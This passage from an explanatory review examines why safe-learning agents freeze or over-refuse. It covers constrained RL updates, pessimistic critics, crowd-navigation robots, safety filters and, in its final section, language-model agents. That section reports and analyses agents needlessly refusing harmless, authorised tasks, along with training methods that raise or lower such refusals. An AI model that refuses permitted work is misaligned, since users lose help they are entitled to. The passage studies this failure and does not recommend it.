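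*SB-TRPO*, which introduces a rival to CPO, uses a two-step example to show how this can go wrong when the limit is zero. If we recast the example as a delivery task, the robot first decides whether to enter a room. Once inside, it either takes a dry path and delivers the parcel, or takes a wet path, slips and loses the parcel. The best policy is to always enter and take the dry path.

Suppose an untrained robot chooses at random whether to go in and which path to take. It goes in half the time and takes the wet path on half of those entries, so it slips in 25% of episodes. The recovery phase can reduce slips by making the robot choose the dry path more often or go in less often, and it reduces them fastest by doing both. It never makes the robot go in more often, because that would create more chances to slip.

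The recovery phase also never ends when the limit is exactly zero. The usual measure of distance between policies becomes infinite if an update cuts an action's probability to zero, so the robot's chance of slipping shrinks but never reaches zero. A robot that initially goes in 10% of the time therefore never delivers more than 10% of its parcels, although it could deliver all of them safely.

An agent can also get stuck once it has reached a useless policy with no cost. Suppose the robot waits outside but would still take the wet path a third of the time if it went in. Going in more often would raise its cost above zero, at least until it learned to stay on the dry path, and CPO rejects any update that it predicts will break the limit. The robot would have to start going in and stop taking the wet path at the same time, but it gets no practice at choosing a path while it waits outside.

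*SB-TRPO* replaces the recovery phase with a quota. Let c* be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. Each update must satisfy

J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) − β(J_C(old) − c*),

and among the policies that do, the algorithm picks the one with the highest return. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the best available cost reduction that the update has to achieve. At β = 1 the rule is the same as CPO's, apart from how it breaks ties. The paper's experiments used β = 0.75, which leaves some freedom to improve the task.

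These invented numbers show one update of the delivery robot under each rule:

| | Goes in | Takes the wet path once inside | Slips | Delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| CPO's recovery phase | 43% | 36% | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| *SB-TRPO*, β = 0.75 | 52% | 34% | 17.7% | 34.3% |

CPO cuts slips by 9.5 percentage points. *SB-TRPO* has to cut them by three quarters as much, about 7.1 points, and can do so while sending the robot in slightly more often.

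For problems with finitely many states and actions, *SB-TRPO* proves that exact updates of this kind converge to the lowest achievable cost and, when β is below 1, to the highest return available at that cost. The practical algorithm combines two updates, one that raises return as fast as possible and one that lowers cost as fast as possible, using just enough of the second to meet the quota. Its guarantee is weaker, because a small enough step is certain not to reduce return only if the cost-cutting update would not reduce it either.

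The quota does not permit cost to rise, so a robot that already waits outside the room has no easy way to stop waiting. An exact update could change both of its habits at once, but a robot that learns from experience has no data from inside the room to guide such a change. In practice, *SB-TRPO* helps by making the agent less likely to get stuck waiting outside.

### Results with a cost limit of zero

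The experiments covered eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each and a cost limit of zero for CPO and the other baselines. Six were navigation tasks at the level with the most hazards, and two had a speed limit. The "safe return" in the table is the average return when any episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | Safe return: *SB-TRPO* | Safe return: CPO | Episodes without a violation: *SB-TRPO* | Episodes without a violation: CPO |
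|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, push | 0.33 | −1.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Point robot, button | 0.9 | −2.4 | 47% | 76% |
| Point robot, goal | 1.6 | −1.3 | 68% | 86% |
| Car robot, push | 0.38 | −1.3 | 71% | 93% |
| Car robot, circle | 7.5 | 0.96 | 99% | 99% |
| Car robot, goal | 1.4 | −0.73 | 66% | 82% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860 | 880 | 100% | 100% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 48 | −3.8 | 98% | 99% |

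*SB-TRPO* had the higher safe return on every task except Hopper, but often with more violations. On the point robot's button task, more than half of its episodes had at least one violation. On most of the navigation tasks, neither method came close to zero violations, so part of *SB-TRPO*'s advantage there came from taking more risk.

The circle and Swimmer tasks give the clearest evidence that CPO was stuck. *SB-TRPO* was about as safe as CPO on both, but it earned nearly eight times the return on the circle task and made real progress on Swimmer, where CPO went slightly backwards. CPO had therefore failed to find better policies that were about as safe as its own.

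CPO had negative returns on the goal tasks, where a motionless robot should score about zero. A robot with a return of −1.3 probably ended up further from its goals than it started, perhaps because it was backing away from hazards. It still had a violation in 14% of episodes.

The comparison does not isolate the recovery phase as the cause, because the main version of *SB-TRPO* also estimated the value of actions directly from recorded episodes, while the rival methods used a learned network. A comparison that varied only β, up to the value of 1 that reproduces CPO, would isolate the recovery phase's effect much better.

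The recovery phase can't be the only cause of negative safe returns. In the same experiments, CPO and C-TRPO, which both have a recovery phase, each had a negative safe return on six of the eight tasks. So did a Lagrangian method with a PID controller, which has no recovery phase.

One likely reason the PID method fails is that its integral term, the running total of past excesses over the limit, can't shrink when the limit is zero, because cost never falls below zero. Violations from the agent's early episodes therefore keep adding to the penalty weight λ for the rest of training. If so, this would still be an early-penalty effect, but one stored in λ instead of in the agent's estimates.

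### Pessimistic cost estimates

Many safe-learning algorithms train a safety critic, a network that estimates how much cost will follow an action. Early in training, critics make large errors, and an underestimate can lead the agent into a hazard, so some researchers deliberately make their critics pessimistic. As calculated earlier, overestimating every cost threefold has the same effect as tripling λ, and pessimism may also interfere with learning.

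*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known pessimistic critic, which estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over. An extra term in its training loss raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the agent's recorded experience. The critic therefore probably overestimates the risk of actions that the policy would choose but the agent has seldom tried.

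The critic supplies the cost estimate for a Lagrangian update and also filters the agent's actions. At each step, the program draws up to 100 candidate actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the safety threshold.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not report any freezing, although their method seems likely to cause it. The method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and its task reward was similar to or better than that of every method tested, including one with no safety constraint. They tested it on five simulated tasks with four seeds. In one task, a four-legged robot's policy began as a controller trained to stand without moving, so strong caution about falling could easily have kept the robot still.

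A stricter failure limit did slow the growth of reward. This agrees with a theorem in the paper, which bounds how far the agent's return can be from the best one after T updates. The safety constraint adds a term proportional to

(λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λ_{T−1})/T,

the average multiplier so far, and a stricter limit makes this term larger. If λ falls quickly enough for the sum to stay bounded, the term shrinks to zero and the agent is only delayed. If λ stays high, the term does not shrink, and the theorem no longer rules out a permanent loss.

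This method did less well in later experiments by Mani and colleagues on the goal and button tasks. It kept costs lower than another method that also reuses old experience, but its task performance was poor. Task performance improved when they added their estimate of the number of steps to danger.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, propose an explanation for such losses. Their agents improve by following the critic's gradient, which indicates the small change to an action that would lower cost the fastest. If the critic rates everything as dangerous, this gradient can disappear. For example, if one path has a true cost of 4 and a neighbouring path 0.5, but the critic rates them at 5.0 and 4.9, the agent has almost no reason to prefer the safer path.

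A flat cost estimate alone should not freeze an agent, because a cost term with no slope doesn't push the policy in any direction. But if the algorithm also adjusts λ using the inflated estimates, λ keeps rising. Small errors in the critic's slope, multiplied by a large λ, can then outweigh the slope of the reward.

Bethell and colleagues try to apply pessimism only where it is needed. They score each recorded action by how much a small change to that record would alter the critic, and the score is high where similar data are scarce. Higher scores make training more pessimistic, and the effect doubles if the estimated cost is above average. After each update, the method also moves the cost estimates of the most uncertain records towards those of similar actions with less uncertain estimates.

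To test their argument that pessimism distorts the slope of a critic's cost map, they compared each critic's map with the true hazards in a task called CarGoal2. The error in the slope was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 0.10 for theirs and 1.95 for the conservative one, which confirmed the distortion.

Whether the distortion stops agents from learning is much less clear. These are the rewards on all six tasks, with costs in brackets:

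| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.60 (1.02) | 6.56 (1.03) | 6.55 (0.96) |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 7.54 (5.65) | 8.65 (5.28) | 8.84 (5.05) |
| CarButton1 (5) | 5.12 (5.96) | 5.48 (5.57) | 6.38 (6.01) |
| CarButton2 (5) | 2.48 (4.04) | 6.45 (6.49) | 7.69 (6.32) |
| FetchReach (5) | 1.98 (3.18) | −1.53 (3.91) | 3.92 (3.20) |
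| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 (0.32) | 4.13 (2.71) | 3.76 (0.20) |

The conservative critic led to higher reward than the ordinary one on four of the six tasks. On CarGoal2, its slope error was more than three times as large, yet its reward was higher and its cost was lower. If flattened slopes were the main obstacle to learning, the conservative critic should have done worse there. It did clearly worse only on FetchReach, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, and its results on that task varied widely.

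The uncertainty-aware critic did well overall, but its advantage over the conservative critic was uneven. Bethell and colleagues report a cost reduction of nearly 40% on CarButton1 relative to an agent with no safety constraint. On that task, the conservative critic had a lower cost but earned less reward, and both critics exceeded the cost limit.

The CarButton2 results show that reward alone can't establish whether an agent is over-cautious. The ordinary critic's agent earned only 2.48, compared with 7.69 for one of the others, but it was the only one of the three whose average cost met the limit. The other two may have earned more by taking risks that the limit did not allow.

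The new critic helps on several tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish why, because it changed how pessimistic the critic was, where the pessimism applied and how the critic handled scarce data. Removing the last change mostly raised cost and affected reward unevenly. A direct test of the flattening explanation would compare two equally pessimistic critics, one that flattens the slope of the estimates and one that preserves it by adding the same amount to every estimate.

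### Objectives that ignore successful episodes

A designer who worries most about bad outcomes may train an agent to maximise the conditional value-at-risk of its return, such as its average return over the worst 10% of episodes. The weakness of this objective is that a successful episode doesn't affect it unless that episode is among the worst.

Suppose standing still returns 0, a safe delivery returns 10, and the robot has already learned to keep out of the water. It sets off in 5 of 100 episodes and delivers every time. Its score is the average return of its worst ten episodes. It stood still in all ten, so the score is 0 and the deliveries have no effect on the next update. The score would still be 0 with 50 or 90 deliveries, but it would be 5 with 95 and 10 with 100.

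Delivering every time is by far the best policy, but training doesn't reward the robot for delivering more often until it already succeeds more than 90% of the time. Early in training, the unskilled robot sometimes falls in the water. These falls make up the worst 10% of episodes, so the updates discourage it from setting off at all. Once it stops setting off, every episode returns 0, which gives it nothing to learn from.

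Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) named this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. To fix it, they start training on the average over all episodes and gradually narrow it to the worst ones. The robot can then learn to deliver while every delivery still counts towards the average, and become more careful later.

The arithmetic alone shows that successes can drop out of the learning signal, whatever the task. How often this freezes agents in practice depends on how rare success is early in training and how small a share of episodes is used for learning. The cleanest test would vary only that share. Similar behaviour can have a different cause, such as the overestimated cost that held back the risk-averse maze agent.

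A designer can also avoid the problem by applying the worst-case average only to cost and using the ordinary average for return. The robot's five deliveries would then raise its score from the start, and the limit would still cover its worst accidents.

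## Robots that stop: crowd navigation and safety filters

The agents in the previous section froze because of a problem in training, but a robot can also freeze without any training. Many robots use a planner, a program that compares possible paths before each move. If the planner rejects every path, the robot stops.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a complex crowd halts or makes needless manoeuvres.

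### How a planner runs out of paths

The planner first predicts where each pedestrian will go, treating each person separately. A common method assumes that people will keep their present speed and direction, with some random variation. The uncertainty grows with every step into the future because the planner has no new observations to correct its predictions. The planner then scores each possible robot path by adding its length to a penalty for likely collisions. It picks the path with the lowest score, takes the first step and starts again with new observations.

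Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide is driving down a corridor 4 m wide. Two people walk towards it side by side, one of them 1 m from the left wall and the other 3 m from it. The planner keeps the robot out of a circle around each person's predicted position. For a prediction t seconds ahead, the circle's radius in metres is

r(t) = 0.3 + 0.2t,

where 0.3 m covers the person's body and the rest covers the uncertainty.

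| Seconds until they meet | Radius of each circle | Gap between the circles | Gap beside each wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 m | 1.4 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 | 0.7 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| 4 | 1.1 m | None | None |

When the pair is two seconds away, the robot can just fit between the circles. When it is four seconds away, the circles span the corridor, although the real gap is more than twice the robot's width. A planner that requires a clear path for the next four seconds will therefore stop the robot. The gap reappears as the pair gets closer, but in a steady stream of people another pair is always four seconds away, so the robot doesn't move. Like the agents that overestimated their costs, it is responding to danger that is mostly absent.

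Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, accepts that shrinking the circles works in sparse crowds but argues that it can't work in dense ones. The paper reviews several attempts. Some researchers built more accurate models of how people walk, and others held the uncertainty constant, because a robot that keeps replanning will soon see everyone again. If the radius stayed at 0.4 m, the gap in the corridor would be 1.2 m at any distance and the robot would drive through.

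### Why better forecasts are not enough

The argument has five steps:

1. The planner predicts people's paths without considering what the robot will do, so it treats those paths as fixed.
2. Suppose its predictions are perfect. The cost of a robot path then depends only on its length and on whether it runs into the known paths of other people.
3. The floor area is fixed, so each extra person leaves less free space. Adding people can make the cheapest path more expensive but never cheaper, and once their paths fill the area, every robot path is too costly.
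4. Uncertainty spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor. On average, a planner with an imperfect forecast can't do better than one with a perfect forecast.
5. Better forecasts therefore can't stop a planner of this kind from freezing in a dense enough crowd.

Suppose four people walk down the corridor side by side, each 0.6 m wide, with their centres 1 m apart. The gaps between them are 0.4 m, so a robot that forecasts their paths perfectly will find no way through. But if the middle two each moved 10 cm outward, the robot would fit between them. People in crowds constantly make room for each other like this, and Trautman concludes that the planner has to model this behaviour.

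In the second step of the argument, "perfect prediction" means knowing the paths people will take if the robot has no influence on them. A planner that could predict how people would respond to each possible robot path would find the gap in the corridor. The argument therefore applies only to forecasts that ignore the robot's effect on people. It also doesn't establish how dense a crowd has to be before a planner using those forecasts freezes, which only experiments can show.

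### Planning with people who make room

Trautman's own planner treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with separate predictions for everyone, including the robot, and considers combinations of paths. For every pair of agents at every time step, it multiplies the probability of the combination by

1 − α exp(−D²/(2h²)),

where D is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly they repel each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two agents are in the same place, about 0.40 if they are h apart and about 0.87 if they are 2h apart. Combinations in which anyone gets too close to anyone else become very unlikely, and in the ones that remain, the robot and the people bend their paths around each other. The planner finds the most probable combination and moves the robot along its part of it.

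Trautman calls the method interacting Gaussian processes, or IGP, after the statistical model that predicts each person's path. An extended version, mgIGP, also estimates each person's destination, such as a pizza counter or a soda fountain.

The first test used video of pedestrians outside a university building. In each of ten runs, each planner had the same start and goal as one recorded pedestrian. A planner that predicted no cooperation took paths averaging 403 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 370 for IGP. Its longer paths weren't always safer. In two runs it passed within 11 pixels of someone, closer than IGP ever came. But the people in the video couldn't react to a robot, and they had already made room for the pedestrian. The test could therefore show that IGP predicted a gap would open, but not that people would make room for a robot.

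### Trials in a university dining hall

Trautman spent about three months driving a robot through the lunchtime crowd in Caltech's Chandler dining hall and collected 488 runs. The robot had to travel 6 m between the food counters at up to 0.3 m per second. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the cooperative planners made predictions for the five people the robot was most likely to hit. At its busiest, the crowd stood shoulder to shoulder, at about one person per square metre.

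Trautman compared IGP and mgIGP with three alternatives:

- A noncooperative planner predicted people's paths as well as mgIGP did, but assumed that nobody would react to the robot.
- A reactive planner drove only straight ahead. About ten times a second, it rejected any speed with more than a 30% chance of a collision and chose the fastest speed left.
- Six human operators drove the robot by remote control.

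Trautman followed the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. Any run that needed such a stop counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs above about 0.8 people per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 15 of 16 |
| IGP | 89 | 28% | 11 of 14 |
| mgIGP | 108 | 19% | 5 of 5 |

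The noncooperative planner's caution made it dangerous. It found no path through the middle of the crowd, so it often moved the robot slowly along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them.

The overall rates exaggerate the benefit of modelling cooperation, because the noncooperative planner faced denser crowds. Crowds of roughly half a person per square metre or more made up 46% of its runs, compared with 19% of mgIGP's. If each cooperative planner had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of densities and kept its own observed rate of unsafe runs at each density, about 32% of mgIGP's runs and 42% of IGP's would have been unsafe. These estimates are rough, since some density groups contain only two or three runs, but both cooperative planners still do better than the noncooperative one. IGP does so despite making cruder predictions about individuals,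 which supports the claim that modelling how people respond matters more than refining the prediction for each person.

Trautman reports that mgIGP performed about as well as human operators at densities near one person per square metre. This can only be true of travel time, because above 0.8 people per square metre every mgIGP run needed an emergency stop, while the human operators never needed one. The noncooperative planner also had decent travel times when it finished, mostly because it finished when the crowd left an opening by chance.

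In a dense crowd, the reactive planner froze, barely moving until people left. It completed no run with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. The crowds that stopped it may have been considerably denser, since the average fell while it waited for people to leave. The planner looked only half a second ahead, so growing uncertainty about where people would go probably wasn't the main cause. It also couldn't steer around anyone who stood in its way.

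Standing still made the problem worse, because customers couldn't tell whether the robot was waiting for them or switched off. When mgIGP was blocked, the robot kept turning on the spot to look for a way through, so people could see it was trying to get past. One customer noticed this and kept stepping in front of it, which Trautman calls the "robot dance". The contrast between the reactive planner and mgIGP may therefore be partly due to how easily people could tell what the robot was trying to do.

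Trautman designed the cooperative planners and also decided when a run had become unsafe. He walked within a few metres of the robot, so some customers may have made room for him. A conference paper with a similar title, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, reports the same 488 runs, so it isn't a replication.

### Later crowd robots

*Frozone* presents a navigation method that doesn't assume people will make room for the robot. The robot looks for pedestrians who are about to cross in front of it and predicts where they will be a moment later. It draws a zone around those positions and turns by the smallest angle that avoids the zone. Turning early lets it use free space before people close it off. In challenging scenes, the method cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods.

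Much freezing is therefore avoidable without a model of cooperation. This is consistent with Trautman and Krause, whose claim is about crowds too dense to leave a free path. The method is meant to reduce freezing at densities of up to one person per square metre. Beyond a certain density, according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely unless people cooperate.

A robot can also learn to expect cooperation, without being given a formula, by practising among simulated pedestrians who avoid it in turn. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, which trains a navigation policy, also argues that effective navigation in dense crowds requires a model of joint avoidance. However, *L2B* (2020) reports that earlier learned planners could still freeze once a space became congested enough. The robot in *L2B* can address the people around it to clear a path.

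Recent field tests are encouraging but hard to compare. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot crossed part of a science museum 20 times during a holiday, often among about ten people, without significant collision or freezing. For safety, it moved only while a human supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have made way for the supervisor. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows one collision-free run in an exhibition venue and calls for broader field studies.

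*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) reports a 95% success rate in a simulated office, compared with 75% for the best rival method. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish collisions from freezes. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many dense-crowd demonstrations don't report controlled densities or test robots in crowds denser than those used in training. Such tests matter here because the argument about perfect prediction applies only above some density.

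The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) still lists dense crowds as an unsolved problem and recommends that planners consider how the robot's actions influence people. So Trautman and Krause's conclusion is still current advice, although these later demonstrations add little direct evidence for it.

### Counting on people to yield

A planner that predicts people will make room will sometimes be wrong, because someone may not have seen the robot or may not want to move. Trautman rejects the simplest model of cooperation, in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, because it would produce an "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous robot. IGP instead models both the robot and the people as adjusting their paths. If a person keeps walking straight ahead, the observations gradually outweigh the prediction that they will yield, and the robot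 goes around them.

A robot that relies on people to cooperate needs enough time to detect when they don't and stop. The dining-hall robot could stop from full speed in about half a second, travelling at most 15 cm. A faster or heavier robot would have to abandon the assumption of cooperation while the person was much further away. Even at the speed of someone using a walking frame, about one mgIGP run in five needed an emergency stop.

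The kind of cooperation built into the planner also has to match what people do. Trautman tried a method designed for groups of robots that all avoid each other by the same rule. It works very well for robots, but people don't follow the rule, and the tracking data in the dining hall were noisy. The robot sometimes failed to respond even when a single person walked straight at it.

In a simulated factory in *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot kept moving even when it had no good path left. With 10 pedestrians, it stayed about a metre away from everyone and had no collisions. With more than about 20, it could no longer find a route outside people's 1.2 m personal space, so it passed closer to them to keep moving. With 50, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. Waiting would probably have been better in some of those situations.

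Whether a waiting robot is over-cautious therefore depends on what its designer allows it to assume. If it may expect people to make room, the best safe policy can plan to move through gaps that haven't opened yet, and a robot that never tries this earns less return than it could. If it has to be safe even when nobody yields, the best achievable return is lower, and waiting may be the right choice.

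### Filters that override commands

The reactive planner in the dining hall rejected dangerous speeds and chose from the rest. A safety filter similarly checks each command from an existing policy before it reaches the motors and overrides the unsafe ones, so a designer can add it without retraining the policy.

One common type uses a control barrier function, a number b that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. Among the commands that satisfy

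(rate of change of b) ≥ −κb,

the filter chooses the one closest to what the policy asked for. The constant κ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge.

Suppose a robot's gripper has to stay at least 5 cm away from a bottle. Let b be its distance from the bottle minus 5 cm, and let κ be 2 per second. The gripper may approach at a speed of up to κb, which is 20 cm per second at 15 cm from the bottle, 2 cm per second at 6 cm, and zero at 5 cm.

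If the bottle is slightly to one side of the gripper's path, the filter removes only the part of the motion towards the bottle, and the gripper moves past. If the bottle is directly in the way, removing that part leaves no motion at all. A sideways move would be safe, but it differs more from the policy's command than standing still does, so the filter stops the gripper. If the policy keeps sending the same command, the gripper never reaches its target.

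*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter of this type with other methods on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 32 simulated tabletop tasks. Each task adds an obstacle, such as a mug or wine bottle, either beside the object the robot has to handle or on the natural path for carrying it. Moving the obstacle by more than 1 mm counts as a collision.

The unfiltered policy, π0.5, turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. AEGIS adds a barrier-function filter to the same policy. SafeHarness, the system that Xu and colleagues built, uses a language model to plan routes around the obstacle. These are its results with GPT-6 Astra as the language model:

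| Method | Success, all tasks | Avoidance, all tasks | Success, Libero-10 | Avoidance, Libero-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no filter | 57.8% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 16.5% |
| AEGIS | 67.5% | 68.9% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% | 77.5% | 96.2% |

The filter improved avoidance on all four groups of tasks and success on three of them. On one of those three, its success rate was 82.8%, higher than SafeHarness's 78.8%. It completed fewer tasks than the unfiltered policy only on Libero-10, where each task has two parts. Xu and colleagues argue that the filter stops an unsafe motion without steering the arm back towards its goal, and that this is a bigger problem when a task needs several interventions. Their explanation is plausible, but the success and avoidance rates don't show how often the arm stopped.

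The lower success rate doesn't prove that the filter made the policy over-cautious, because the filter may still have increased the number of tasks completed safely. On Libero-10, the unfiltered policy avoided the obstacle in only 16.5% of episodes, so it completed the task safely in at most 16.5%. With AEGIS, the share of episodes completed safely could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, given its success and avoidance rates.

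### Replanning after a veto

SafeHarness also rejects unsafe motions, but it looks for another way to do the task. The language model draws a route on an image of the scene, and a separate program checks it before the arm moves. The program rejects any route that takes the gripper, or an object it is holding, within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The model then proposes another route. If the arm gets stuck on the way, the model plans again from where it stopped. When an object is right beside the obstacle, a second component chooses how to grasp or release it, usually with an approach from the far side.

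SafeHarness and AEGIS are very different systems, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of replanning. Xu and colleagues test this better by adding the components one at a time to the same language-model agent, with GPT-6 Astra in every version. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of episodes in which the agent neither moved the obstacle nor completed the task.

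| Version | Success | Avoidance | Safe success | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| With robot skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| Skills and safe grasping | 56.9% | 49.4% | 39.4% | 10.0% |
| Skills and route checking | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% | 15.6% |
| Full SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% | 13.8% |

The language model alone avoided the obstacle fairly often, partly because it failed before getting near it. Giving it robot skills raised its success rate but caused many more collisions, despite instructions not to touch the obstacle. The skills came from scenes without obstacles, and the agent often replayed them unchanged.

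Route checking raised SafeHarness's safe success from 18.8% to 64.4% without increasing the share of episodes that ended in neither success nor a collision. That share should have risen if the checks had mainly made the arm stop. SafeHarness therefore became safer without reducing task success, at least on these tasks.

Xu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 trials of each. Using the older GPT-5.5, the agent without the safety components completed 27.5% of the trials and avoided the obstacles in 45%. With SafeHarness, these figures rose to 65% and 82.5%.

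Replanning works only if some route passes the check. On a crowded shelf, every route may come within 12 cm of an obstacle, even if the arm could safely pass at 6 cm. The program would then reject every proposal, and the robot would be stuck for much the same reason as the one in the corridor.

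## Language-model agents that refuse or abandon safe tasks

In SafeHarness, a language model proposed routes and a separate program vetoed the unsafe ones. Many language-model agents have no separate checker, so the same model picks each action and decides whether it is acceptable. These agents call tools, which are programs that read files, send messages or book flights.

### How caution enters training

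Developers often use reinforcement learning in the last stage of training a language model. The model writes several responses to a request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated kinds more likely. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave this process an explicit cost weight. They trained one network to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, and then maximised

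reward score − λ × harm score.

They adjusted λ during training to enforce a limit on average harm, as in the Lagrangian methods used for simulated robots.

The R/C threshold applies here too. Suppose a helpful answer has a reward score of 4 and a harm score of 0.5, while a refusal scores zero on both. Refusing scores best once λ is above 8. If a user asks how to "kill" a frozen computer program and the harm network misclassifies the question as violent, it might give the answer a harm score of 2. The threshold then drops to 2, so at λ = 4 training favours refusing a harmless question.

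Other methods have no λ. Instead, a language model judges complete attempts at a task, and its instructions determine how it weighs safety against getting the work done. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, MOSAIC. The agent plans, optionally writes out a safety check, and then calls a tool, answers or refuses. It makes four attempts at each task, and the judge compares every pair and picks the attempt that is safer and more appropriate. A win earns one point and a tie half a point, so each attempt scores between 0 and 3. Further terms reward correct formatting and penalise long-windedness, but none rewards finishing the task, so completion counts only as far as the judge considers it part of appropriate behaviour.

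Suppose three of the four attempts finish a harmless task but skip a precaution, and the fourth refuses. If the judge prefers the refusal and rates the other three as equal, the refusal gets 3 points and the others get 1 each, so training makes refusals more likely. The scores would be the same whether the skipped precaution protected a shopping list or a company's payroll, because a win is always worth one point. An attempt that took the precaution and finished the task might have beaten the refusal, but training can't reward such an attempt until the agent produces one.

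MOSAIC's effect on caution depended on the model. Agarwal and colleagues tested three trained models on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that need similar steps:

| Model | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks it attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 0.51 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 0.66 → 0.70 |
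| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 0.77 → 0.75 |

Training halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score and made it refuse only slightly more harmless tasks. Qwen3-4B-Thinking refused considerably more of them after training and became hardly any safer. Phi-4 refused almost half of its harmless tasks before training, which made it much less cautious but somewhat less safe. If a refused task counts as zero, the average score on harmless tasks rose from about 0.44 to 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.44 to 0.61 for Phi-4, but fell from 0.57 to 0.54 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

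On a different benchmark, Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed 85% of harmless tasks after training, up from 44%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer getting stuck in endless reasoning. Judged only by its unfinished tasks, the model would have looked frozen before training, although caution was not the main cause.

### Training against needless refusals

Training can also treat a mistaken refusal as an error to correct. Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to read an agent's reasoning before each action and rewrite it if necessary, after which the agent chooses its action again. The training examples included good reasoning left unchanged, reasoning redirected away from forbidden actions, and needless refusals revised so that the agent continued authorised work.

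They used AgentBoundary, their benchmark of matched tasks, to compare this two-sided corrector with an untrained one and with Thought-Aligner, an existing corrector designed to make agents safer. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of risky-looking but authorised tasks the agent completed, and the second is its safety rate on routine-looking but forbidden tasks.

| Agent | No corrector | Untrained corrector | Thought-Aligner | Two-sided corrector |
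|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% / 99.5% | 46.7% / 87.6% | 32.6% / 99.7% | 57.8% / 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% / 91.2% | 56.4% / 89.7% | 51.6% / 95.2% | 58.9% / 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% / 87.2% | 38.9% / 88.6% | 45.3% / 90.7% | 55.6% / 97.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% / 83.5% | 41.9% / 83.9% | 37.3% / 88.7% | 50.8% / 94.1% |

The two-sided corrector doubled GPT-5.5's completion of authorised tasks without making it less safe on the forbidden ones. The untrained corrector also got GPT-5.5 to do more, but made it clearly less safe. Across all ten agents that Yang and colleagues tested with the two-sided corrector, completion rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks rose by an average of 5.4 points.

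The comparison with Thought-Aligner doesn't isolate the effect of penalising needless refusals, because Thought-Aligner has half as many parameters as the two-sided corrector and different training data. The two-sided corrector was also trained on different tasks built on the same principle as the test tasks. With this corrector, GPT-5.5's safety rate over all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The table doesn't show this drop, which came from more unsafe actions in the versions that it leaves out or scores only for completion.

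Retraining the agent itself can damage its competence much more. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Sun, Liu and Weng fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a set of 18,749 examples that mixes refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. On their own safety benchmark, the model then handled 91.4% of harmful requests safely, up from 44.1%, but its accuracy on BFCL, which tests multi-step tool use, fell from 64% to 17%.

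Sun and colleagues conclude that the model became overly cautious and largely stopped calling tools. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget skills, so part of the loss may be due to forgetting rather than caution. Fine-tuning another copy on only the ordinary tool-use examples would help separate the two effects. The AgentAlign paper had reported little loss of ability, but it measured ability on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, which are easier than BFCL's.

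### From a single answer to a series of actions

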